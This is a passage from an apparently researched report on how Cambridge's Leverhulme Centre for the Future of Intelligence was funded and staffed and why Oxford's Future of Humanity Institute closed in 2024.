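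The tone of the announcements depended on their audience. In the university's press release, the word "risk" appears only in the passages about CSER, and "superintelligence" and "safe" do not appear at all. But Ó hÉigeartaigh posted the same release on FLI's website with his own introduction, writing that CFI would have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core". He added that its remit would be broader than CSER's focus on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. He described the remit to effective altruists as only "slightly broader".

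That one adverb is weak evidence, because Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted under the forum post that he had been working too quickly, after a reader pointed out an unfinished sentence. Haste is less likely to explain why his introductions told people already worried about AI that safety was the centre's main business, while the university's release described opportunities to the general public.

### Presentation or a real change?

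Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh may have wanted a second centre on AI risk and described it in neutral terms because the Trust did not fund advocacy. The same few people were behind both centres, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of the "core" supports this explanation. But he was writing for CSER's donors, and he had good reason to assure them that CSER was still interested in the subject they cared about.

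The centre's early projects suggest that the broad description wasn't only for show, since most of them don't seem to be about advanced AI and its dangers. Price counted ten projects in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an article for European philosophers of science written after CFI opened in October 2016. Some of the work dealt with aligning AI with human values, a central problem in Bostrom's book. Other researchers would study how to make machine learning systems fair and their decisions understandable to people, which mattered for software that banks and employers were already using. Other projects covered AI and democracy and the stories people tell about AI.

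The Future of Humanity Institute's work on AI strategy in the same year was much closer to the original worry. According to the institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016), Bostrom's paper on openness also considers whether one power or several would control advanced AI.

Price gave only some of CFI's projects as examples, and he may have picked the ones that would appeal to philosophers. But a much later estimate supports the same conclusion. Posting as Sean_o_h on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ó hÉigeartaigh responded to a count of people working on AI safety and governance that included 25 full-time staff at CFI. He thought that perhaps a quarter of them, about six, did work specifically relevant to governing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. He had little reason to understate the number, since a higher one would have made his own centre look more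 important to the forum's readers. The estimate is weaker evidence of what he and Price intended in 2015, because a research centre can change a great deal in ten years.

There were also good reasons, apart from the ban on advocacy, to broaden the subject. The Leverhulme Trust asked for "new disciplinary mixes" in its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), and a centre devoted to superintelligence would have given political scientists and literary scholars less to do. Ten posts on superintelligence might also have been hard to fill. In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Beckstead that he expected moderate difficulty finding the last four or five postdocs for CSER's larger programme, which covered existential risk in general. A broader centre also avoided duplicating CSER and the Strategic AI Research Centre.

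The founders stated their opinions openly once they had the money. Price, Russell, Rees and Tallinn co-wrote *We need the best of human intelligence*, an essay for a general audience in The Long and Short. It describes making thinking machines "safe and beneficial" as one of the great challenges of the century. Price also wrote that CFI had "a clear practical goal", to help people make the best of AI, and wanted strong links with policymakers.

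The change was real as well as convenient. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh presumably chose their words with the Trust in mind, as any applicant would, but they then set up the projects they had described. As a result, AI safety got much less than £10 million out of the award.

### Why the bid won

Neither the Trust nor Cambridge appears to have published the application, a referee's report or any comparison with the losing bids. When the results came out, the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, praised all four winning centres for bringing "the highest calibre of expertise" to exciting subjects. The only official comment specific to the Cambridge bid is one sentence in a newsletter, where the Leverhulme Trust (2016) wrote that CFI would "develop a new interdisciplinary research field on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence".

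That sentence closely matches what the Trust had asked for, and it is the best evidence that the bid won because it fitted the scheme. But the Trust may have taken its description from the application. The proposal was also risky in the way the Trust liked, since nobody could be sure there was a subject to study. Still, many of the losing bids must also have fitted the scheme, because universities had spent months choosing bids that would, so fit alone doesn't explain why Price's bid beat the others.

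The timing was good. In December 2014, the month the Trust announced the scheme, Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre to study the impact* also mentions Google's purchase of DeepMind for £400 million and Facebook's new AI research centre. The Puerto Rico conference and FLI's open letter followed in January 2015. A referee who had never heard of AI safety could now find a list of eminent computer scientists who thought it deserved research, and a long agenda of problems to work on. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CFI was building on the "Puerto Rico Agenda" and thanked Musk for boosting the field, but he was writing for FLI's website and would very likely have mentioned both anyway.

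Publicity could also have hurt the bid, because Musk's $10 million made it harder to argue that nobody else would pay for research on the long-term effects of AI. Some of the attention came too late to matter, since Foreign Policy magazine named Bostrom one of its Global Thinkers in the same week that the Trust announced its winners. On balance, the events of January probably helped, mainly by making the subject respectable among computer scientists, whom the Trust very likely asked to review the bid.

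It is less clear that Cambridge won because of its famous partners. According to Fundermental, Marshall listed claims about scholarly standing as a common failing of unsuccessful applications. Chris Thomas won a centre for York in the next round without a global network, and he told Inge that keeping the main collaborators in one place can be an advantage. He also warned that different disciplines need time to learn each other's language. Both would be difficult for a centre with one spoke in California.

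Marshall said that all the 2015 winners would have international collaborations, so the Trust evidently favoured such collaborations in that round. Ghahramani, Russell and Shanahan brought expertise to the bid as well as their reputations. Without them, it would have come from a philosopher and a geneticist, neither of whom had built AI systems.

Earlier grants probably did little to impress the referees directly, because CSER's record was thin. FLI's award may have reassured them if they knew of it in time. The Trust also had some experience of Bostrom's colleagues. By April 2014 it had agreed to fund research at FHI on population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different people or different numbers of people. The grant would pay for Toby Ord, part of the philosopher Hilary Greaves's time and a new researcher. It came under a different scheme, but it shows that the Trust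 was willing to fund abstract philosophy about the future.

Earlier money mattered more because it paid for somebody to write applications. Price, Rees and Tallinn all had other commitments. CSER's first £84,000 helped to pay for Ó hÉigeartaigh's time. Other grants may have been paying him by 2015, but without that early money the centre might not have had anyone free to develop a proposal for four universities. The award was more than a hundred times the £84,000. In his post about it, Ó hÉigeartaigh thanked the effective altruism community and said that its financial and intellectual support had made "a huge difference" over the previous couple of years.

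## Did the Cambridge centre's posts become permanent?

By May 2026 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) had at least two academics in jobs that Cambridge had advertised as permanent. These were not the research jobs that the Leverhulme grant was meant to fund. The university created both largely because it needed people to teach master's students about the ethics of AI. Most of CFI's researchers probably still had fixed-term posts.

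### What ten years of money could buy

In December 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh expected CFI's executive director to start in October 2016 and its postdocs, about ten of them, to start around April 2017. The postdocs would have fixed-term posts. On later funding, he wrote only that the founders would "aim to build longer-lasting funding on top of this".

Ten years of funding was long by the field's standards, but the centre had to spend the whole grant, so none of it would remain afterwards. If the Trust had let Cambridge invest the £10 million and spend an illustrative 4% a year, the centre would have had £400,000 a year indefinitely, enough for five postdocs at CSER's 2014 estimate of £70,000 each. Spending the whole sum instead provided £1 million a year for a decade, enough for ten postdocs and their running costs.

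Cambridge sometimes creates a permanent post and names its source of funding. According to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices by the General Board* (2025), the university established a Professorship of Public Policy "in perpetuity" from July 2026, and a fund for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy will cover the full salary. Cambridge seems to have published no such notice for a professorship at CFI or CSER.

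### Other people's grants

CFI opened in October 2016 and then raised money from other funders. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, pays for a programme on social justice and sustainability in technology that CFI runs with the University of Bonn. Some of the programme's jobs are small, such as the one advertised in the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant in AI Policy and Design Practice (Part Time, Fixed Term)* (2025), which was for one day a week for 12 months, at a salary that works out at about £7,000 a year.

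CSER relied on short-term money even for its director. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, a page about a $1 million grant, states that FLI's support paid for a five-year director's post and that CSER could not have recruited the historian Matthew Connelly without it. Connelly started in July 2023, but in October 2024 the university was advertising for his successor. The University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered a contract of one year initially, and listed among the new director's tasks to "secure longevity for the Centre within the University".

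In January 2025, the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed ten researchers, all research associates or assistants, and 29 former members of staff, which suggests that people came and went often. Yang Liu, who had worked on decision theory for advanced AI in CSER's first years, was among those who had left. Shahar Avin, who had arrived at about the same time, was still there as a senior research associate after more than eight years, but it seems unlikely that many others could have built such a long career at CSER.

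### Why teaching makes jobs last

When a research project ends, its funder has no further reason to pay the people who worked on it. But a degree course needs lecturers every year, and the university can pay them from student fees for as long as students keep applying.

Suppose, for example, that a master's course admits 25 students who each pay £15,000, bringing in £375,000 a year. If an assistant professor costs £65,000, including pension and national insurance, the course can employ two and have £245,000 left for administrators, rooms and the university's central costs. The next year's students bring in the same amount, so nobody has to write a grant application, although the university risks the subject going out of fashion.

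CFI began teaching well before its grant ran out. By November 2023 Cambridge had launched the UK's first master's degree in the ethics of AI, according to ITV's *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology benefits humanity* (2023). CFI and the university's Institute of Continuing Education run the MSt in AI Ethics and Society, which attracts people from a range of professions. CFI also has an MPhil in the Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, which probably started in 2022.

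Some of the resulting jobs are outside CFI. Garfield Benjamin, one of the MSt's leaders, works for the Institute of Continuing Education, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Garfield Benjamin*.

### The Institute for Technology and Humanity

In November 2023 the university put CFI and CSER into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with a third centre, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). Stephen Cave of CFI was the institute's first director. At the launch, the institute described itself as a "home" for the three centres and a "useful umbrella structure", and each centre kept its own name and subject.

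The change mattered more for administration than for research. The institute belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, alongside faculties such as Classics and Philosophy, which have long employed permanent lecturers. It spends about £6 million a year, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), an advertisement for someone to run its administration. That job is permanent, unlike most of the institute's research posts.

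Joining a School did not by itself make anyone's post permanent. Almost a year after the launch, CSER advertised its directorship as a one-year post. But the institute expanded the teaching, which strengthened the case for hiring lecturers. CSER planned an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, and CHIA planned an MPhil and a PhD in Human-Inspired AI, all to begin in October 2025.

### Which of the new posts were permanent

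The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced six new assistant professors for the 2025–26 academic year, two at each centre. They have nearly the same title and similar salaries, but only the two at CFI got permanent posts. The table gives these six and the other comparable jobs that the institute advertised from about 2024:

| Centre | Subject of the post | Advertised | Terms | Appointed |
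|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | Social science of AI | December 2024 | Permanent | Lucius Caviola |
| CFI | AI and ethical design | December 2024 | Permanent | Dorian Peters |
| CFI and Engineering | Responsible machine learning | July 2025 | Permanent | Not announced |
| CFI | Policy or law of AI | By mid-2024 | Fixed-term | Probably Christoph Winter |
| CFI | Teaching for the MSt | 2024 | 12 months at first | Not announced |
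| CSER | Global risk and resilience, two posts | 2024 | Four years | Charlotte Hammer, Alexandru Marcoci |
| CSER | Global risk and resilience | December 2025 | Three years at first | Not announced |
| CHIA | Human-inspired AI, two posts | July 2024 | Four years at first | Ariel Goldstein, Umang Bhatt |

The two filled CFI posts last until the retiring age, provided that the person completes five years' probation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Social Science of AI* and *Assistant Professor in AI and Ethical Design*. Caviola's job was due to start in September 2025, so he should finish his probation in 2030. Ordinary Cambridge lecturers had the same kind of terms in 2010, before CFI or CSER existed.

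According to both documents, the opening reflects "student demand for tuition and supervision" and CFI's plans for more courses. They list teaching as the post's first purpose and research as its second. This is good evidence that the degrees led to the permanent jobs, although the university has not published the budget for those jobs.

Teaching did not always make a post permanent. Hammer and Marcoci were also hired to lead a degree, and the University of Cambridge's advertisement *Assistant Professor* gave them most of its teaching, but on four-year contracts. This was most likely because the course was new. When the university wrote the advertisement, nobody knew whether students would come, and a four-year contract let it find out before committing to permanent posts.

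The history of CFI's own MPhil fits this explanation. In that course's second year, the University of Cambridge advertised a fixed-term job helping to lead it, in *Assistant Professorship in the policy or law of AI, data and algorithms*. CFI advertised the two permanent posts a little later, once it had evidence of demand. If CSER's course follows the same path, its posts could become permanent towards the end of the decade. By December 2025 the university already called CSER's course "popular" in *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025), but it still had funds for only three years of the extra post.

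Even CFI's established courses use temporary teachers. The University of Cambridge's *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics* (2026) offered a one-year job on the MSt at 80% of full time. The job was cover for somebody who was expected back, which makes it less worrying.

### The staff in May 2026

The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* named 27 academic staff on 12 May 2026. It gives their titles and not their contracts, so most of the classification below depends on how Cambridge advertised the job or on what the title usually means:

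| What is known about the post | Number | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised as permanent | 2 | Caviola, Peters |
| Title suggests a permanent post | 3 | Claire Benn, Ramit Debnath, Winter |
| Professorship in another faculty | 1 | Anna Korhonen |
| Last advertised as fixed-term | 3 | Rachel Adams, Sonja Amadae, Bhatt |
| Research title, usually fixed-term | 11 | Avin and ten at CFI |
| Teaching or management title, terms unclear | 7 | Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh and five others |

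So 14 of the 27 probably had fixed-term posts, and between 2 and 13 had permanent ones. The list also leaves out Goldstein, Hammer and Marcoci, who all took four-year jobs. Including them, 17 of 30 probably had fixed-term posts.

The row for Benn, Debnath and Winter is the least certain. The institute calls Debnath and Winter "University Assistant Professor", the title it also gives Caviola and Peters, while Bhatt, who has a four-year post, is an "Assistant Professor". The longer title seems to indicate a permanent post. But Winter works on the law of AI, and the only job in that field that CFI is known to have advertised was fixed-term. Cambridge may have made his post permanent afterwards, or the title may not reliably indicate permanence. Benn leads the MPhil and has risen from assistant to associate professor, which suggests but doesn't prove that her job is secure.

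Avin's title has also improved, from senior research associate to assistant research professor. His is still a research post, although the new title sounds like a lecturer's. There is no sign that the university has agreed to pay him if his grants run out.

CFI has ten people with research titles, about as many as the founders promised in 2015. All ten are in Cambridge, whereas the original postdocs were to be spread over four universities. Leverhulme does not pay for all ten. Beryl Pong, for example, has a fellowship from UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder. CFI has therefore kept up its numbers by finding new grants, much as Ó hÉigeartaigh intended, but it has not made those research posts permanent.

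The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Institute for Technology and Humanity vacancies* listed three new research jobs in early 2026, including a postdoc on "digital minds", and all were also fixed-term.

### Are the permanent posts about AI risk?

Neither of the two confirmed permanent posts is mainly about AI risk. Peters designs technology for health, wellbeing and learning. Caviola studies the effects of AI on society and the psychology of moral decisions. The job description for his post listed AI and justice, the economic and social impacts of AI, and AI and wellbeing as examples of teaching topics. Applicants for either post needed publications in AI ethics or a closely related subject, while knowledge of particular AI systems was desirable but not required.

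The third permanent post comes closer to AI safety. The University of Cambridge's *University Assistant Professor in Responsible Machine Learning* (2025) lists it as one possible area of research, alongside fairness, ethical use and making a system's decisions understandable. The university could have appointed somebody who works on keeping advanced AI under human control, or somebody who studies bias in lending software. Nobody on the institute's list had that title by May 2026, ten months after applications closed. The university may not have filled the post, or the person appointed may be listed only among the engineers.

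If Winter's post is permanent, he is the strongest candidate for a permanent academic at CFI who works mainly on AI risk. He works on the law and policy of general-purpose AI, advises the European Union's AI Office and founded the Institute for Law & AI, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Christoph Winter*. Benn works on ethics and the philosophy of technology.

Alexandru Marcoci at CSER is the clearest example of a lecturer in AI risk. The Centre for Science and Policy's page *Dr Alexandru Marcoci* describes his particular focus as "AI risk and governance", and he specialises in AI within the degree he teaches. He was previously a senior research associate at CSER, so the lectureship was a step up, but it lasts four years.

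The two permanent posts that CFI is known to have filled are both in AI ethics or social science, and neither is mainly in AI risk. The permanent post shared with Engineering could fall into either category. The three people whose titles only suggest permanence include at most one specialist in the risks and regulation of very capable AI.

These categories are rough, because someone who teaches AI ethics can also write about human extinction. Permanent academics can largely choose their own research, so Caviola could spend the rest of his career on AI risk. But CFI did not hire him or Peters to work on that, and their successors may have different interests.

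The pattern follows from how the jobs came about. Donors funded research on superintelligence because they were worried about it, whereas students pay for a qualification they can use. Many MSt students already have jobs in which they must decide how an organisation should use AI, so a university that creates posts to meet their demand will naturally choose people who can teach fairness, law and design. CFI's broad remit made this easy. CSER's MPhil tests whether enough students will pay to study catastrophes too.

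### When the Leverhulme money runs out

If the Trust counted the ten years from CFI's opening, which Price dates to October 2016, the funding period ended around October 2026. The Trust may have given CFI longer to spend what was left, but neither the Trust nor Cambridge seems to have announced an extension or replacement funding.

The centre is still open. In September 2026 the home page of the Institute for Technology and Humanity still listed all three centres, with CFI under its Leverhulme name. That summer the institute announced several new projects, including a Digital Wellbeing Observatory and AI for Social Good. Judging by their titles, none is about superintelligence.

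Cambridge is also asking the public for money. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a page on the university's fundraising site, repeats Stephen Hawking's warning from the 2016 launch that AI could be the best or the worst thing for humanity. A separate page invites gifts to the whole institute so that its research can continue. Universities are always fundraising, so neither page is evidence of a crisis, but a centre with a new ten-year grant would have less need for donations.

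The institute should be able to manage the loss of the grant, which at £1 million a year was about a sixth of what the three centres now spend together. The grant must have been a much larger share of CFI's own budget, and people with research titles are most at risk. The lecturers are safer because fees bring in money every year and because the university has committed to at least two of them.

The executive director's job was the first that the founders planned to fill in 2015. A decade later, Cambridge offered it as temporary cover at three days a week, while Cave helped to run the institute. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* was open only to existing university staff and was for one year from 1 January 2026.

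## Why did the Oxford posts end?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. A few months earlier, the Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, had decided not to renew the remaining staff's temporary contracts. FHI had plenty of money, since one donor alone had awarded it more than $20 million. But it needed the faculty's permission to hire, and from 2020 the faculty rarely gave it.

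### From 12 people to about 40

By the time FLI's grant ended in August 2018, FHI hardly needed it. Open Philanthropy had become its main funder and had given it £1.6 million in 2017. FHI was taking in and spending about £1 million a year, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), and it planned to use £1 million of the 2017 grant to raise its reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million. Those reserves could run the institute for more than a year, while its reserves in 2014 would have lasted less than two months.

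The next grant was much larger. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* describes awards in July 2018 of up to £13.4 million over three years, or about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what FHI had been spending. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes the grant as the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Only £6 million came up front, and much of the rest depended on whether FHI could find people to hire.

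FHI used the money to expand in three main directions. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt ran a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute to establish themselves. Another team worked on biological risks. Allan Dafoe had arrived in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, which became FHI's largest team.

FHI does not seem to have published its staff numbers or income for every year, but there are figures for some of them:

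| Date | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 12 | Budget of about £700,000 a year |
| End of 2016 | About 24, including associates | £1.4 million in new pledges that year |
| March 2017 | Not stated | Income of about £1 million a year |
| Just before the pandemic | About 40, plus interns and visitors | Up to £13.4 million awarded over three years |
| June 2022 | Back to the 2017 level | Freeze on fundraising |

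FHI never spent a large part of the 2018 award. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and then stopped the hiring altogether.

### Why a freeze was enough to empty the institute

According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the faculty froze hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his book about people who try to prevent catastrophes, dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. FHI sometimes negotiated an exception, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million over two years for FHI's early-career researchers, to be paid through the university. It is unclear how much of that FHI managed to spend.

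A hiring freeze would do little harm to a department of permanent lecturers for several years, but FHI gave people contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that it offered extensions to about 30% of them. An institute with 40 people on two-year contracts, half of which end each year, would lose 14 people a year if it renewed 30% of the expiring contracts. It would normally hire 14 replacements, but under a hiring freeze it would shrink to 26 people after one year and 12 after two, without any dismissals or redundancies.

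These numbers are invented. FHI shrank more slowly because several senior researchers stayed for more than a decade, but it shrank for the same reason. In his personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg admits that the high turnover was not good for anyone's career and "really bit us once we could not hire".

Some people also left because of the conditions. Dafoe's programme moved out of the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape the faculty's restrictions. Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs at the institute, left in June 2022 after months of sometimes working 22-hour days. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that it felt as if FHI "was dying a slow death".

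In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, with an apology. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. A critic had found the email and was about to release it. The university suspended Bostrom and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When they asked the university what would happen to FHI, it refused to discuss the matter with anyone but the director, who was Bostrom. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he went back to work. Within a few months the faculty decided to let the last contracts run out. Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer.

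### Slow administration, or hostility?

FHI's staff blamed the faculty. Their best-known evidence is "the Oxford", a joke unit that one administrator defined as the work of reading and writing 308 emails. It took that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. This was presumably an unusually bad case, since someone counted the emails. But FHI depended on grants and hired new people every few months, so it had to go through some version of this process repeatedly.

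A more serious example involved Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project that forecast the first wave of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A donor offered the money, but the project needed software engineers from outside the university, and accepting the grant would have been so complicated that the expansion never happened. Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants too slowly for a crisis. That seems fair, though it would be true of most universities in most crises.

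Sandberg adds that FHI could hardly ever appoint a senior person whose discipline belonged to another faculty. It also struggled to appoint anyone without a conventional academic career, which he thinks sometimes kept out candidates from under-represented groups.

Every former employee whom Ough interviewed believed that the freeze and the other restrictions were meant to stifle the institute. Several thought relations had worsened in 2018, when the philosopher Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty. Bostrom would not discuss individuals, but he said new rules and procedures were "instituted to throw sand into the gears". He wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. Staff also suspected that the faculty had sabotaged their attempt to move to the Faculty of Physics.

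There is good evidence that administration was slow, but much weaker evidence that the faculty was hostile. Timpson declined to be interviewed, so nearly all the testimony comes from one side, and nobody has published a document that shows what the faculty intended. An overworked faculty might also have stopped FHI from hiring simply because it could not handle more contracts and grants. To people at FHI, this would have looked much the same as an attempt to get rid of the institute.

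### FHI's own part in the quarrel

Some of the harshest judgements of FHI come from people who had worked there and wanted it to succeed. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to manage it before he ran CSER, wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He left in April 2015, before Open Philanthropy made any of its grants and three years before Timpson became chair, so neither the grants nor Timpson can have started the trouble.

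The offences were small. Staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and they travelled without filling in risk assessments. Ough heard that FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. None of this would justify closing an institute, but each lapse made work for the same administrators FHI then needed to process its grants quickly.

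Cotton-Barratt addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with the staff and some allies. In it, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put little effort into communicating with his staff. He argued that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that the institute had suffered for it. Somebody else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but had "set us back administratively by about a year".

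Other accounts of Bostrom's habits fit this description. He worked mostly at night, spent half of each year with his family in Montreal, and disliked interruptions so much that Singh remembered knocking on his door only seven or eight times in five years. These habits were better suited to writing *Superintelligence* than to running a 40-person organisation in a dispute with its landlord. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, considered his leadership autocratic and thought he had ignored warning signs. She also thought that much of FHI's research was poor, though most other former members would disagree.

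In 2019, FHI's staff held a brainstorming session about what might destroy the institute, and many of them suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze. Another suggestion was that too much of their research stayed in private Google documents, where it had little influence. A participant told Ough that the document recording these suggestions also seemed to have stayed private and had little influence.

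Both explanations are probably true. FHI broke small rules because it found them slow and pointless. The faculty then trusted it less and supervised it more closely, which gave FHI more rules to complain about. It is unclear from the testimony whether better manners would have saved FHI, though Cotton-Barratt evidently hoped so when he wrote his letter. Toby Ord, one of the senior researchers, said at a farewell gathering in a pub that FHI's end had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

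### What Oxford said

Oxford's public explanation is three sentences long. The Oxford Times quotes a spokesperson as saying that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after such a review. The spokesperson acknowledged the institute's contribution to an "emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work.

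Oxford's statement explains very little, since a university could use the same words about any closure. It does not mention the freeze, the unspent money or Bostrom's conduct. When Ough sent Oxford a detailed list of questions, the university replied with the same statement.

More specifically, Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. The email cannot explain the freeze, which began more than two years before anyone in the faculty is likely to have heard of the email. It may have made it harder to find anyone willing to defend the institute in 2023, and so may the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business in late 2022. Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruist causes, and FHI had shared a building with the Centre for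 Effective Altruism since 2021.

The explanation about bandwidth is probably partly right, since it agrees with Sandberg's remark that the faculty had too few administrators. But administrators cost money, and FHI had millions that it was not allowed to spend. Open Philanthropy even gave $400,000 for FHI's administrative and operational costs through an outside charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Oxford has never explained why it could not use donations to pay for the staff needed to manage FHI. Perhaps it didn't want a faculty's administration to depend on one donor, or perhaps it no longer thought the institute was worth the trouble.

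### Papers, ideas and donors' money

A faculty is more willing to put up with paperwork for people who do work it values. Oxford's philosophers teach and publish in philosophy journals, whereas FHI's researchers had no duty to teach and most were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough also writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty, though he gives no figures for the faculty.

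In its early years, FHI had to produce ordinary academic work because its funders expected it. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Members of the faculty sat on the panels that appointed FHI's researchers, and FHI chose people whose work those members could understand. FHI's papers, even those written mainly to satisfy funders, gave Oxford's philosophers a reason to regard its staff as colleagues.

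Donors then removed the need for such papers. Open Philanthropy shared FHI's aims and attached few conditions, so FHI's staff felt less and less pressure to publish in the usual way. This freed the research, as Sandberg says, but it also left FHI with little reason to care what the faculty thought of it.

But the faculty still had to process every contract, visa and grant, and there were now many more of them. Oxford had also usually waived its full-cost rule for gifts to FHI. If it did the same for the 2018 award, FHI's growth made more work for the faculty and gave it little teaching, few philosophy papers and little overhead in return. At Cambridge, by contrast, CFI had begun to bring in students and their fees.

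FHI's money could not secure its independence either. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to argue for more autonomy with Oxford's vice-chancellor, and staff told Ough that the appeal was badly received. That reaction is understandable, because a university that gives in to such an appeal lets its largest donors decide how it runs its departments.

The subject itself was probably not the problem. The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty, also studied the long-term future and employed William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. It was still open when Ough wrote his chapter in 2025, and he describes it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible". This is only one comparison, and the younger institute had had less time to make enemies. But it suggests the faculty could tolerate big questions about the future from people who wrote recognisable philosophy.

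Senior staff looked for other solutions. Bostrom could have kept charge of the research and handed the management to a chief executive. FHI could have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, or left the university as Dafoe's team had. None of this happened, partly because the staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

### Sandberg's advice to a successor

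Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, and his final report includes a short section on FHI's failures. First, FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to have a stable relationship with its faculty. Second, it several times made what he calls serious missteps in communication because it misjudged how other parts of the university would take a message. He recommends finding friendly local people who can translate. Third, FHI kept the informal habits of a small group after it had become a large one, a mistake he more or less admits any business school could have warned it about.

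In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* he compares Oxford to a coral reef, full of odd holes where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. He also suspects that FHI's members came to share one picture of the world and did not challenge it enough. He would like to see several such institutes that disagree with each other.

He advises that long-term funding with few restrictions on the topic is worth more than a large sum. FHI's history supports this, since the institute could not spend its largest grant.

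His advice on jobs is harder to accept. He still recommends short renewable contracts, because Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, and a two-year contract let FHI take a chance on an unusual candidate. He thinks these contracts also put off careerists and attracted people who loved the work. No doubt they did, but they must also have put off people with children or mortgages, and they meant the university didn't have to keep any of the institute's staff. Short contracts are reasonable for an organisation that controls its own hiring, but FHI didn't, and a successor inside a university probably wouldn't either.

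Sandberg doubts that anyone could recreate FHI by copying its rules. He quotes a colleague who thought it had depended on the right people and a particular intellectual culture, and that an administrator who reproduced the structure without them would fail. He is also unsure that an institute should last for ever. FHI began as a three-year project, and he passes on a friend's suggestion that every organisation should close after 20 years and restart only if people still need it.

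### Where the people and programmes went

The Centre for the Governance of AI is the clearest survivor, having left Oxford early enough to avoid the worst of the freeze. It is independent, so it can raise money and appoint people without a faculty's approval. Other former staff work at AI companies, in think tanks and in government.

Among the senior researchers, Sandberg went to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, an academic institute that is not part of a university. He hopes that a new centre there, Mimir, will become something like FHI for northern Europe. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up trying to build safe AI, and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, still works on AI strategy. Ord first moved within the university to the Oxford Martin School, which had funded FHI at the beginning. By 2025 he was working with MacAskill and another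 former FHI researcher at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is based in Oxford but not connected with the university.

Bostrom told Ough that he was relieved to hear FHI would close. He had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out". He was in no hurry to take another university post, saying, "I feel I've had my fill of academia."

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy. The lab promised "big-picture thinking" about a future in which AI helps people flourish, and it hired an entirely new staff. Ough assumes that the university meant the lab to replace FHI, though Oxford does not appear to have said so.
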